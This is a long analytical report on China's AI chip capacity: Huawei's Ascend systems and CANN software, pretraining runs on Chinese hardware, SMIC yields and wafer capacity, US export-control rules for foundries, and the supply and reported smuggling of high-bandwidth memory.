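Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by putting more of them on one fast network. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 chips in a single rack. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in the last quarter of 2026 and will connect up to 8,192 chips. The table's network figures come from Epoch AI, and each system's speed is the chip's rated speed multiplied by the number of chips.

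| | CloudMatrix 384 | Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Nvidia NVL72 with B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 8,192 | 72 |
| Bandwidth per chip, one way | 0.4 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Network | Full speed between any two chips | Hierarchical | Full speed between any two chips |
| Total speed at 16 bits | 307 PFLOPS | More than 4,200 PFLOPS | 162 PFLOPS |
| Total speed at 8 bits | Not supported | 8,470 PFLOPS | 324 PFLOPS |

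Bandwidth figures often count both directions. *Ascend 910* lists 2,016 GB/s for the Ascend 950, which describes the same link as the 1.0 TB/s in the table. Comparing the larger number with Nvidia's one-way figure would make Huawei's link look twice as fast as it is.

The CloudMatrix fills 16 racks, 12 with chips and 4 with switches. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that chips in different nodes (groups of eight) exchange data at most 3% more slowly than chips in the same node. The team, most of whom work for Huawei, attributes this to switches that have enough capacity for every chip to send at full speed at once. In the clusters that trained Pangu Ultra, by contrast, each chip's link to other nodes ran at only 25 GB/s, a sixteenth of the speed in the CloudMatrix.

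Huawei can't sustain 1.0 TB/s between all 8,192 chips. According to Epoch AI, 64 chips share a rack, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight groups. Each chip can send data into the network at 1.0 TB/s, but data for a distant chip may then have to queue at shared links. Huawei has not published the bandwidth between two halves of the system, so outsiders can't calculate how much the system slows down when all the chips communicate at once. Bandwidth in Nvidia's system also drops sharply, from 900 GB/s inside the rack to 100 GB/s outside it, so Nvidia relies on software to keep the heaviest traffic inside.

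Huawei's approach uses more electricity than Nvidia's. Blablová and Rahman list 700 watts for the 910C and 1,200 for the B300. On those figures, the chips in a CloudMatrix draw about 269 kilowatts and those in an NVL72 about 86. The CloudMatrix uses 3.1 times the power for 1.9 times the 16-bit arithmetic, not counting its switches and optical links. If the Nvidia system trains in 8 bits, which the 910C doesn't support, the two systems do about the same amount of arithmetic.

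### Which models suit a large network

Mixture-of-experts models gain the most from a large, fast network. Many of their layers consist of separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 256 experts per layer and uses 8 at a time, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are active for any one token. This saves arithmetic, but the experts usually sit on different chips, so in layer after layer each chip has to send its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts and collect the results.

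A larger network lets engineers spread the experts over more chips without sending tokens across slow links. Each chip then holds fewer experts, which suits chips with little memory. Zuo and colleagues spread DeepSeek's R1, which has the same structure as V3, over 320 logic dies in Huawei's CloudMatrix, with one expert on each die. The system produced 1,943 tokens a second per chip, compared with the 1,850 that DeepSeek reported on Nvidia's H800, which does arithmetic faster. But this result is for inference, not training, and Huawei chose the test conditions.

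A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so it has no expert traffic. Its heaviest exchanges come from tensor parallelism, and groups of eight chips were enough for Pangu Ultra. A rack of 72 chips easily fits such groups, so a dense model gains much less from a network of thousands of chips.

Training also puts other loads on the network. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, measured them while training DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion weights, on CloudMatrix hardware. Before the team improved the software, communication took 52% of the chips' working time. Traffic between experts took less than 8%, which suggests that Huawei's network handles it well. Tensor and data parallelism together took 25%, and pipeline parallelism took 19%, much of it spent waiting. Limited memory was partly responsible for the communication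 time. Each logic die has only 64 GB, so the initial set-up had to split each matrix among four dies, which then repeatedly combined their results.

### CANN, CUDA and the cost of immature software

Developers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch, as a series of operations on large blocks of numbers. Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN turn these operations into instructions for the chip. Each contains a driver that controls the hardware, a runtime that manages memory and schedules the work, and libraries of kernels, which are small programs that each perform one operation. Both also have libraries for exchanging data between chips.

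Zuo and colleagues call moving existing programs to CANN "almost friction-free". *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), which describes a text-and-image model trained entirely on Ascend chips, gives a more mixed account. One added line redirected the program's CUDA calls to Huawei's software. But a common kernel for attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, did not exist for Ascend, and the kernel that ran the experts was unsuitable because it was written for GPUs. The developers had to rebuild both parts from Huawei's own kernels.

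A program can also run correctly but slowly. In *SLAI T-Rex*, one attention kernel took 17% of the computing time, but its arithmetic units were busy for less than a tenth of that. The software also split simple steps into many tiny kernels, each of which read its numbers from memory and wrote the results back, and a single training step launched more than 200,000 kernels. The team merged many of the small ones, had an AI agent rewrite some of the slowest, and changed how the dies shared the model. Utilisation rose from 11.67% to 34.22%, almost tripling the useful work done by the same chips. The team started from an open-source set-up for a new and unusual model, and mature software would leave less to gain. Still, assuming 40% utilisation for every Ascend cluster could overstate a cluster's output by a factor of three or more.

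CUDA had a head start of about twelve years, and much of Nvidia's advantage comes from its customers. According to Epoch AI, leading AI companies push the chips to their limits, find the bottlenecks, and help Nvidia fix them in software or in the next chip. Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei. A shortage of chips gives them a strong reason to optimize their programs, and many publish their models and methods. Huawei already sends engineers to help customers such as Baidu and Tencent adapt programs, which should show it where its CANN software fails. AI agents that write kernels may speed this up, since they can do some of the work that otherwise requires scarce specialists.

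Epoch AI thinks the loop is at an early stage, because Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. Licensed sales of Nvidia chips add to China's compute but may therefore slow how quickly CANN improves. Huawei will also have to redo some of its tuning for the Ascend 950, because its design differs from the 910C's.

### What counts as training on Chinese chips

"Trained on Ascend" can describe very different amounts of work. Pretraining builds a model from random weights and usually takes trillions of tokens. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, adjusts a finished model and often takes a tiny fraction as many. Inference runs the model without changing its weights.

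In September 2025, DIGITIMES reported that Huawei and Zhejiang University had used 1,000 Ascend chips to train DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of DeepSeek's existing R1 adapted to be stricter about content. This was post-training, as was the work on V4-Pro in *SLAI T-Rex*. The V4-Pro work updated every weight but used only about 10,000 fine-tuning examples, whereas DeepSeek had pretrained the model on more than 32 trillion tokens. Tom's Hardware calls the V4-Pro result genuine but notes that it doesn't show that the chips can pretrain a frontier model. DeepSeek's plan to run its models on Huawei chips doesn't show this either.

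Online accounts often list GLM-5, by the Chinese developer Zhipu, among the models trained on Huawei chips, but *SLAI T-Rex* cites it as an example of post-training that depends on software for Nvidia's or Google's chips. The paper mentions this only in passing, and without a statement from Zhipu on the pretraining hardware, GLM-5 shouldn't count as a Chinese-chip model. China Telecom made a more specific claim in 2024, saying it had trained two models entirely on Chinese chips, one of them with a trillion weights.

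A complete pretraining run on "Chinese chips" may have depended on foreign factories, because some of Huawei's 910Cs contain foreign-made parts. Such a run is still evidence about Huawei's designs, network and software.

### The pretraining runs so far

The most useful figures come from Huawei's two papers and the model card for *LongCat-2.0*, a 2026 model from Meituan, a company best known for food delivery.

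| | Pangu Ultra | Pangu Ultra MoE | LongCat-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 135 billion | 718 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active weights | 135 billion | 39 billion | About 48 billion |
| Chips | 8,192 | About 6,000 | More than 50,000 |
| Tokens | 13.2 trillion | – | More than 35 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.1×10^25 FLOP | – | 1.0×10^25 FLOP |
| Reported utilisation | Over 52% | 30% | – |

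Pangu Ultra reached 43% utilisation after the team fixed the pipeline. Merging kernels and overlapping communication with computation raised this to 52%. At that share of a 910B's speed, the run would have taken about 77 days. Pangu Ultra MoE began at 18.9% on 4,000 chips, and most of the improvement again came from software. Its final utilisation is much lower than that of Pangu Ultra, a dense model, because tokens have to travel between experts and some experts receive more tokens than others, so their chips finish late. At its reported speed, the cluster would need 79 days for every 10 trillion tokens. More recently, Huawei said it had pretrained openPangu-2.0-Pro, a model with 505 billion weights, entirely on 910Bs, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code*.

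Huawei, which has the best access to its own engineers, has had much more success training models on its Ascend chips than DeepSeek, an early customer. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips in 2025. Epoch AI says that Huawei sent a team to help but that they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei was training large models on Ascend chips at about the same time, so the failure probably had more to do with software and reliability than with the chips' arithmetic.

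LongCat-2.0 is stronger evidence because its developer, Meituan, doesn't make the chips. Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model, and xyzlabs reports in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* that the company reduced daily failures by more than 70%. In Meituan's comparison, LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, just above GPT-5.5's 58.6 but well below Claude Opus 4.8's 69.2. Meituan has not named the chipmaker, but it calls the hardware "superpods", a term Huawei also uses.

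Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls LongCat-2.0 the largest model yet to complete full training on Chinese chips. It is the largest by total weights, but its training took no more compute than Pangu Ultra's a year earlier, because the model used so few of its weights for each token. Meituan's advance was to train on about six times as many chips as Huawei had used.

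Those chips seem to have run at low efficiency. Meituan says pretraining took "millions of accelerator-days". If that means at least two million, each accelerator averaged no more than 58 TFLOPS. For a 910C, this would be about 7% of its rated speed, or about 15% if Meituan counts each of the chip's two logic dies as an accelerator, as *SLAI T-Rex* appears to do. The total may also include restarts and training on very long texts, for which the rule of thumb underestimates the arithmetic.

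A run the size of Grok 4's would be a much harder test. Even if 50,000 910Cs reached 30% of their rated speed, they would need about 16 months, longer than the nine months or so that Epoch AI considers worthwhile. A Chinese developer would need either more chips than Meituan used or faster ones. Nobody has yet published a training run on Chinese chips at that scale.

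## Estimating how many logic dies China can make

How far Chinese chips can support larger training runs depends partly on the supply of logic dies. An estimate of how many China can make multiplies three numbers:

working dies per month = wafers per month × dies per wafer × yield.

A wafer is a silicon disc, 300 millimetres across, on which a foundry prints many dies before sawing them apart. The number of AI chips equals the number of dies multiplied by the share of wafers that goes to AI chips, then divided by the number of logic dies in each chip, which is two for Huawei's Ascend 910C and 950. The number of dies per wafer can be calculated from the dimensions of the die and the wafer, but outsiders have to estimate SMIC's advanced capacity and its yields, and they disagree about both.

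### Why Huawei shrank its dies

A wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², but rectangular dies can't fill a disc to its edge. A common approximation for dies of area A, in square millimetres, is

dies per wafer = 70,700 / A − 942 / √(2A).

The simplest model of yield assumes that defects land at random, on average D per square millimetre, and that a single defect ruins a die. Then

yield = exp(−A × D).

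In an example, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² Kirin 9020 phone chips work. That rate implies about one defect for every 384 mm² of silicon. The table applies the same defect density to larger dies.

| Die area | Example | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | Kirin 9020 phone chip | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| 400 mm² | One logic die of the Ascend 950 | 143 | 35% | 51 |
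| 665 mm² | One logic die of the Ascend 910C | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| 800 mm² | Close to the largest printable die | 65 | 12% | 8 |

A wafer yields fewer working dies when the dies are large, because fewer fit on it and a smaller share of them work. Huawei cut its die area by 40%, from 665 to 400 mm², and got 3.6 times as many working dies from each wafer. That is enough for 25 Ascend 950s, compared with seven 910Cs. Each 950 is slower than a 910C, but the wafer still supplies 2.4 times as much 16-bit computing power.

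Epoch AI thinks yield was probably the reason for the change, since the 950 depends much more than the 910C on SMIC, whose process is less mature than TSMC's. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also describes smaller dies, joined by advanced packaging, as a way for Chinese designers to get reasonable yields and large volumes.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that 70% of the phone chips worked. If only half worked, the yield of a 400 mm² die would be 13%, and each wafer would produce 19 working dies instead of 51. If 85% worked, the yield would be 62%, and each wafer would produce 89.

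The model also underestimates the number of usable dies, for two reasons. Real defects tend to cluster, so they ruin fewer large dies than randomly scattered ones would. And a chipmaker can often switch off faulty cores and still sell the die. An analyst who counts such dies as working should lower the average speed per chip.

### How SMIC prints dense circuits without EUV

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light and on its lens. The best DUV machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, can print parallel lines about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. The finest wires in a 7-nanometre process are about 40 nanometres apart, and those in denser processes are closer.

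SMIC can make finer features by patterning the same layer repeatedly. In one common method, engineers print lines 80 nanometres apart, coat them with a thin film, and etch the film away except on the sides of each line. They then remove the original lines. This leaves two thin walls for every line, spaced 40 nanometres apart, which serve as the stencil for the next step. Repeating the procedure halves the spacing again. Further exposures cut the long lines into the shapes the circuit needs.

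According to Epoch AI, going further with DUV would require more complex patterning, reduce throughput, raise costs and make the process more likely to fail. A machine that exposes a layer four times instead of once can process only a quarter as many wafers in that step. Each exposure also needs its own deposition and etching, and each new pattern has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. If every extra step spoiled 1% of the dies, thirty extra steps would spoil about a quarter of them.

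The number of DUV machines is still unlikely to limit SMIC. Suppose, using round figures for illustration, that a machine exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time, and that each wafer needs 50 DUV exposures. One machine could then handle about 2,000 wafers a month, and 30 machines about 60,000. China has several hundred DUV machines by the American Enterprise Institute's estimate, though many of them make less advanced chips.

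SMIC's densest process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors in a square millimetre. That is about half the density of TSMC's N3P, which fits 224 million and which Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. A circuit that fills 400 mm² on N3P would therefore need about 790 mm² on N+3. Even if both foundries had the same defect density, the yield would fall from 35% to 13%, and a wafer would produce 8 working copies instead of 51. Splitting the circuit between two dies of about 400 mm² raises this to 25 copies, because the foundry can test the dies first and pair only the good ones. However, the two dies then have to exchange data across the package, which is slower than on a single die.

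Epoch AI expects the twofold gap in density to last through 2030. SMIC's next process, N+4, should reach about 137 million transistors per square millimetre, and Huawei will probably use it for the Ascend 970 in 2028. TSMC plans to bring its 1.6-nanometre process into production by the same year.

### How much SMIC can produce

The most detailed public estimate of SMIC's capacity comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below will reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call these figures conservative. The estimate is more than a year old and covers capacity, not actual output.

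The US House Select Committee on China believes China's output is much lower. It wrote in its 2026 report that SMIC "has yet to produce advanced logic chips at production volume". The Committee relies on an October 2025 analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which put the yield of Ascend chips at 5% to 20%, compared with 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell. The Institute also noted that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found stockpiled foreign components. The Committee also cites American officials who estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, a figure that Patel and colleagues consider far too low.

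Part of the disagreement is about whether to count all advanced wafers or only those used for AI chips. SMIC could run 45,000 advanced wafers a month and still make few AI chips, because most wafers go to other products. Patel and colleagues say only a fairly small share went to Ascend dies in 2025, since small phone chips made more business sense at SMIC's yields.

Phone chips also give a rough minimum for SMIC's capacity. Huawei's phones sell in the tens of millions, according to Epoch AI. Making thirty million chips a year of the Kirin 9020's size would take about 8,000 wafers a month at a 70% yield, and more at a lower yield. If SMIC makes most of these chips, the Committee's statement can't be right for 7-nanometre logic in general, although it may have been right for AI chips.

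The teardowns are weaker evidence than they seem. As long as Huawei had TSMC dies in stock, it had good reason to use them first. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but thought many would go unused for lack of HBM; unused dies don't appear in teardowns. Teardowns of several Ascend 950s from different batches would be a much better test.

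The low yields are plausible, though. The example above gives a yield of 18% for a die the size of the 910C's, near the top of the Institute for Progress's range. If that range refers to 665 mm² dies, the defect densities it implies would give yields of about 16% to 38% for the 950's smaller dies. The next table shows how many wafers SMIC would need to make a million Ascend 950s a year, ignoring packaging losses.

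| Yield of a 400 mm² die | Wafers per month | Share of a capacity of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 1,900 | 3% |
| 35% | 3,300 | 5% |
| 16% | 7,300 | 12% |
| 5% | 23,000 | 39% |

At yields of 16% or more, SMIC could supply a million 950s with about an eighth of its estimated capacity or less. Logic dies would limit Huawei's output only if yields were extremely low, if SemiAnalysis had overestimated the capacity several times over, or if Huawei wanted many millions of chips. Patel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and think HBM runs short first.

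Capacity figures usually refer to the end of a year, so applying them to the whole year overstates output when capacity is growing. If SMIC went from 45,000 wafers a month to 60,000 during 2026, the average was about 52,500, and a wafer started in the autumn may not become a finished chip until the next year. Output claims can also be checked against the number of dies that fit on a wafer. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month", but that many wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, before any losses. The claim makes sense per year, since an 18% yield would give about 3.4 million dies annually.

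### Imported tools and new factories

SMIC can expand because China kept buying foreign equipment. According to the House Select Committee, China spent $38 billion on products and services from major foreign toolmakers in 2024. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. Five Chinese companies already under American restrictions were among the toolmakers' top customers in those years.

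Much of this was legal, because many of the controls apply to particular companies or factories rather than the whole country. Patel and colleagues also write that when the United States announces new controls, Japan and the Netherlands often follow about six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies order years' worth of equipment in the meantime. ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV machine that many Chinese factories can still buy, can make 7-nanometre logic and probably denser chips, if the owner can accept or subsidise the low throughput and yield.

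Machines also need spare parts, software updates and repairs. The Committee cites a December 2025 report in the *Financial Times* that Chinese factories had upgraded older ASML machines with second-hand parts and the help of outside engineers, and used them to make 7-nanometre phone and AI chips. Counting only new machines would miss some of the growth in capacity. American officials can't easily check where a machine ended up, since a visit needs Chinese permission, can take months to arrange and happens under escort.

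Huali Microelectronics and Huawei now need watching as well as SMIC. The Committee cites a Reuters report that Huali is preparing a 7-nanometre line at its Shanghai factory. At the time of the Committee's report, that factory was not on the Entity List, and the suppliers of its tools were unknown. Huawei is also building factories, and Patel and colleagues say it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They cite reports that factories they believe to be Huawei's could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. That forecast was based on plans, and a factory produces nothing until its equipment is installed. Estimates should count these plants separately from SMIC's 60,000 wafers, and only once there is evidence of production.

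Chinese toolmakers are replacing some of the imports. According to Chinese press reports cited by the Committee, the domestic share of chipmaking equipment used in China rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Naura and AMEC sell tools for etching and depositing thin films, but Chinese suppliers still trail foreign ones in most of the tool categories needed for advanced chips.

China is furthest behind in lithography. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese advanced lithography machines until after 2030. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. A usable machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and has to run reliably for thousands of hours. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with its machines only around 2019. China may need less time, since it knows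 the method works and can hire people with experience, but its prototype is still years away from affecting how many logic dies it can make.

### How Huawei got dies from TSMC

Huawei's largest known supply of foreign dies came through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo ordered the dies from TSMC as if they were for its own products, then passed them on to Huawei, which had been cut off from TSMC since 2020. The scheme became public in October 2024, when TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a logic die made by TSMC.

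In an August letter to BIS, the House Select Committee on China (2026) valued the wafers at roughly $500 million and dated the deliveries to 2023 and 2024. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million dies, enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs. At the yield in the example above, SMIC would have needed about 200,000 wafers to make that many dies, which would take four and a half months of its entire advanced production at end-of-2025 capacity.

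An estimate of the chips China has should include these dies, but they aren't evidence of how many dies China can make. They were also a one-time supply, and in September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up the last of them within nine months. TSMC could face a $1 billion penalty and has stopped working with some other customers over similar concerns.

Huawei may still be getting other dies from TSMC. Patel and colleagues believe it has used shell companies to order network switches and data-centre processors, the latter made on a 5-nanometre process. They infer this partly from the products themselves and don't name the companies. If they are right, SMIC has more capacity for AI chips because it doesn't have to make these parts.

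### What foundries have to check

Before the Sophgo case, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually known as the foundry due diligence rule, explains why this didn't work. A chip with fewer transistors can still exceed the performance limits, and a customer can order a modest die and have a packaging company combine it with others. Contracts often kept foundries from analysing a customer's design files, and even with the files it can be hard to tell how fast a chip will be.

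The rule therefore relies on facts that a foundry or a packaging company can check. A foundry that makes a logic die at 16/14 nanometres or below must presume that the die is a controlled AI chip for data centres and needs a licence. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) lists three ways to overcome the presumption.

- A designer that BIS has approved or that counts as authorised states that the chip is below the performance limits.
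- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and verifies the number of transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list packages the chip and verifies the number.

The basic limit for the second and third routes is 30 billion transistors. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, the limit can reach about 40 billion, depending on whether the chip has HBM and on the year of export.

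BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek, and 24 packaging companies. Authorised designers are companies that BIS has not yet approved but that come from Taiwan or close US allies. The foundry has to vet them and report to BIS every three months. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gives these designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval. After that date, a designer can keep its authorised status for only 180 days from its application.

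Companies with headquarters in China can't be approved or authorised, but they could still use the other two routes. The House Select Committee called this a fundamental flaw. It argued that a Chinese designer could stay just below the transistor limit, leave out HBM and still get an AI chip that exceeds the performance limits. This looks feasible based on Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800. At the same ratio, a chip with 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900, well above the limit of 4,800. A Chinese designer might not match Nvidia's efficiency, but it could exceed the limit with just over 80% of the H100's TPP per transistor.

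There was also doubt about whether the rule still applied. Its worldwide licence requirement had first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. The Committee warned in its August letter that foundries might conclude they no longer had to check their customers, although as far as it knew, TSMC and others were still doing so.

In November 2026, BIS amended the presumption, which implies that it still applies, and closed some of the routes around it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the change gives the US government oversight of companies from certain countries that want to use advanced factories elsewhere. The South Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that designers can no longer rely on a transistor count from the foundry or the packaging company if they or their ultimate parent are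 based in China, Russia or another country of concern. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. All these designers now need approved or authorised status, or a licence.

Under the new rule, TSMC would have needed a licence to make Sophgo's dies, whatever Sophgo said about them. But Morrison Foerster notes that the restriction depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. A shell company in another country could still use the old routes if it hid its Chinese owner and stayed below the transistor limit. CSIS also doubts that BIS has the capacity to enforce requirements that depend so heavily on what companies report about themselves and their customers.

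The change may also reduce the number of AI chips SMIC can make. Patel and colleagues point out that Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi have their chips made at TSMC, which leaves more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips. On 이's account of the rule, these phone chips now seem to need a licence too, because they are logic dies on advanced nodes. If BIS refused, some of the orders could move to SMIC, leaving fewer wafers for Ascend dies.

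### Huawei's plan to stack logic dies

Because SMIC can't print much denser circuits, Huawei plans to stack one layer of logic on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers put almost twice as many transistors above each square millimetre of the package without shrinking them. Some signals can also take a short vertical path instead of a long wire across the die, which saves time and power.

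The layers need far more connections than the solder bumps used in HBM can provide. Huawei's manufacturing partners will instead use hybrid bonding, which directly joins tiny copper pads on the two layers. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its flash memory. Export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines, but they do restrict some of the tools for making vertical connections through the silicon, which matter more for stacks of three or more layers.

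Huawei is using LogicFolding in phone chips first. Huawei reports that its first folded Kirin, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor, uses 41% less power and reaches a 13% higher peak clock speed. Only part of the chip has two layers. The first Ascend with LogicFolding, the 990, is due in 2030, and Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031. Nvidia is expected to stack logic in 2028, using much denser dies.

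Large AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. If a manufacturer bonds two whole wafers before cutting them, it can't choose which dies end up together, and a pair works only if both dies do. With the yields from the example, 49% of the stacked pairs of 137 mm² dies would work, but only about 12% of the pairs of 400 mm² dies and less than 2% of the pairs of 800 mm² dies. Bonding failures would lower these figures. The manufacturer could avoid pairing good dies with defective ones by testing the dies first and bonding them one at a time, but this is slower and requires aligning every die separately.

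Heat is the other big problem. A phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend uses hundreds. In a stack, heat from one layer must pass through the other to reach the cooler, and both layers draw power through the same small area. Huawei may have to run a stacked Ascend more slowly, so that it performs worse than its transistor count would suggest.

LogicFolding also does little to increase the number of chips China can make. A chip with two full layers of logic needs twice as much silicon, so the same wafers provide at most half as many chips. Stacking can make each chip faster and lower the power per operation, but most of any increase in total computing power would still have to come from more wafers or higher yields.

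## Estimating memory supply and total chip output

SMIC can probably make enough logic dies for several million AI chips a year, but China has far too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with them. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Chinese-made HBM would be enough for at most 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million if China had enough HBM for all its advanced logic capacity. They also noted that in the 2025 trade talks, China asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Estimating China's chip output in 2026 therefore mostly means estimating its memory supply.

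### Why HBM is hard to make

HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers, which China produces in large quantities. Popa (2026) reports in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that China's CXMT has 10% of the world's DRAM revenue, the fourth-largest share.

To turn DRAM into HBM, the manufacturer etches tiny holes through each die and fills them with copper, so that signals and power can pass between the stacked dies. It then grinds the wafers down to tens of micrometres thick, cuts out the dies and bonds them in stacks of 8 or 12. Such thin dies crack and warp easily, and one bad die or connection can ruin the whole stack.

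Small differences in the success rate per layer therefore make a large difference to the share of stacks that work. If each layer succeeds 96% of the time, 72% of 8-layer stacks work. At 85%, only 27% of 8-layer stacks and 14% of 12-layer stacks do. Popa relays a report that CXMT's yield for HBM3E, an advanced generation of HBM, is 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. If both figures are for 8-layer stacks, each layer succeeds 82% to 86% of the time at CXMT and about 96% of the time at SK Hynix.

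Export controls cover only some of the necessary tools. Epoch AI lists American machines for etching the holes as controlled but Tokyo Electron's as uncontrolled. The machines that fill the holes with copper are controlled, while those that thin and cut the wafers face few restrictions or none. Patel and colleagues add that the best bonding machines for HBM3 are off limits but that CXMT can use older, slower ones without much extra cost. CXMT also stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and was still not on the Entity List as of September 2025. The controls have probably slowed CXMT more than they have blocked it.

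### The December 2024 controls and the foreign stockpile

China could buy HBM freely until the end of 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) introduced a licence requirement. The rule took effect on 2 December, but companies had until 31 December to comply with most of it, according to a government notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024).

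BIS set the limit by memory bandwidth density, a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. The law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* (2024) gives the threshold as 2 GB per second per square millimetre and explains that the foreign direct product rule extends the control to stacks made outside the United States. A fast HBM2E stack, two generations behind HBM3E, supplies about 460 GB per second from roughly 110 square millimetres. Its density is therefore about twice the threshold, so the rule covers it. This conflicts with Patel and colleagues' description of the rule as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E.

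The press had reported for months that the controls were coming. Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the deadline, according to Patel and colleagues. Samsung, which had struggled to sell its HBM to Western AI chipmakers, supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. A 910C uses eight 16 GB stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips.

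Epoch AI estimates how much of this was left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 166 million GB. From late 2024 through 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. These chips contain 97 million GB, but if a fifth of all packages failed, Huawei used about 122 million. The remaining 45 million GB would supply 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate.

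Modest errors change this estimate a lot because it is a small difference between two large numbers. The remainder would supply only 150,000 chips if Huawei got 70% of the stacks, and 410,000 if it got 90%. Patel and colleagues had expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025.

### Suspected smuggling

Under the 2024 rule, once HBM is part of a larger package whose main function is processing, BIS judges the package by the processor's performance and ignores the memory. Smugglers have reportedly exploited this by attaching good memory to useless processors.

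The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, which Stan summarises, describes the method. One smuggler runs a chip design company whose processors are too weak for any data centre. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia bond Samsung and SK Hynix memory to these processors and ship the packages to Hong Kong as low-end chips. Couriers carry them to the mainland in luggage and car boots. Workshops there heat the packages until the solder softens, lift off the memory and throw the processors away. Many memory stacks crack or warp in the process.

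The evidence for this HBM smuggling is thin. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* notes that the report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures or failure rates. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the rules, and SK Hynix says it hasn't supplied Huawei since 2020.

Epoch AI estimates the smuggling from the revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors that allegedly shipped HBM to China. It treats any revenue above their usual level as smuggling, converts it into memory at $15 per GB, and assumes 80% of that memory goes to Huawei. By this estimate, which Epoch AI calls highly speculative, the memory smuggled in 2025 let Huawei save enough of its stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs in 2026, and the memory smuggled in 2026 is enough for 80,000 950DTs. Patel and colleagues, who had exposed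 the alleged trade, thought in September 2025 that it had stopped, because the distributors' revenue was back to normal.

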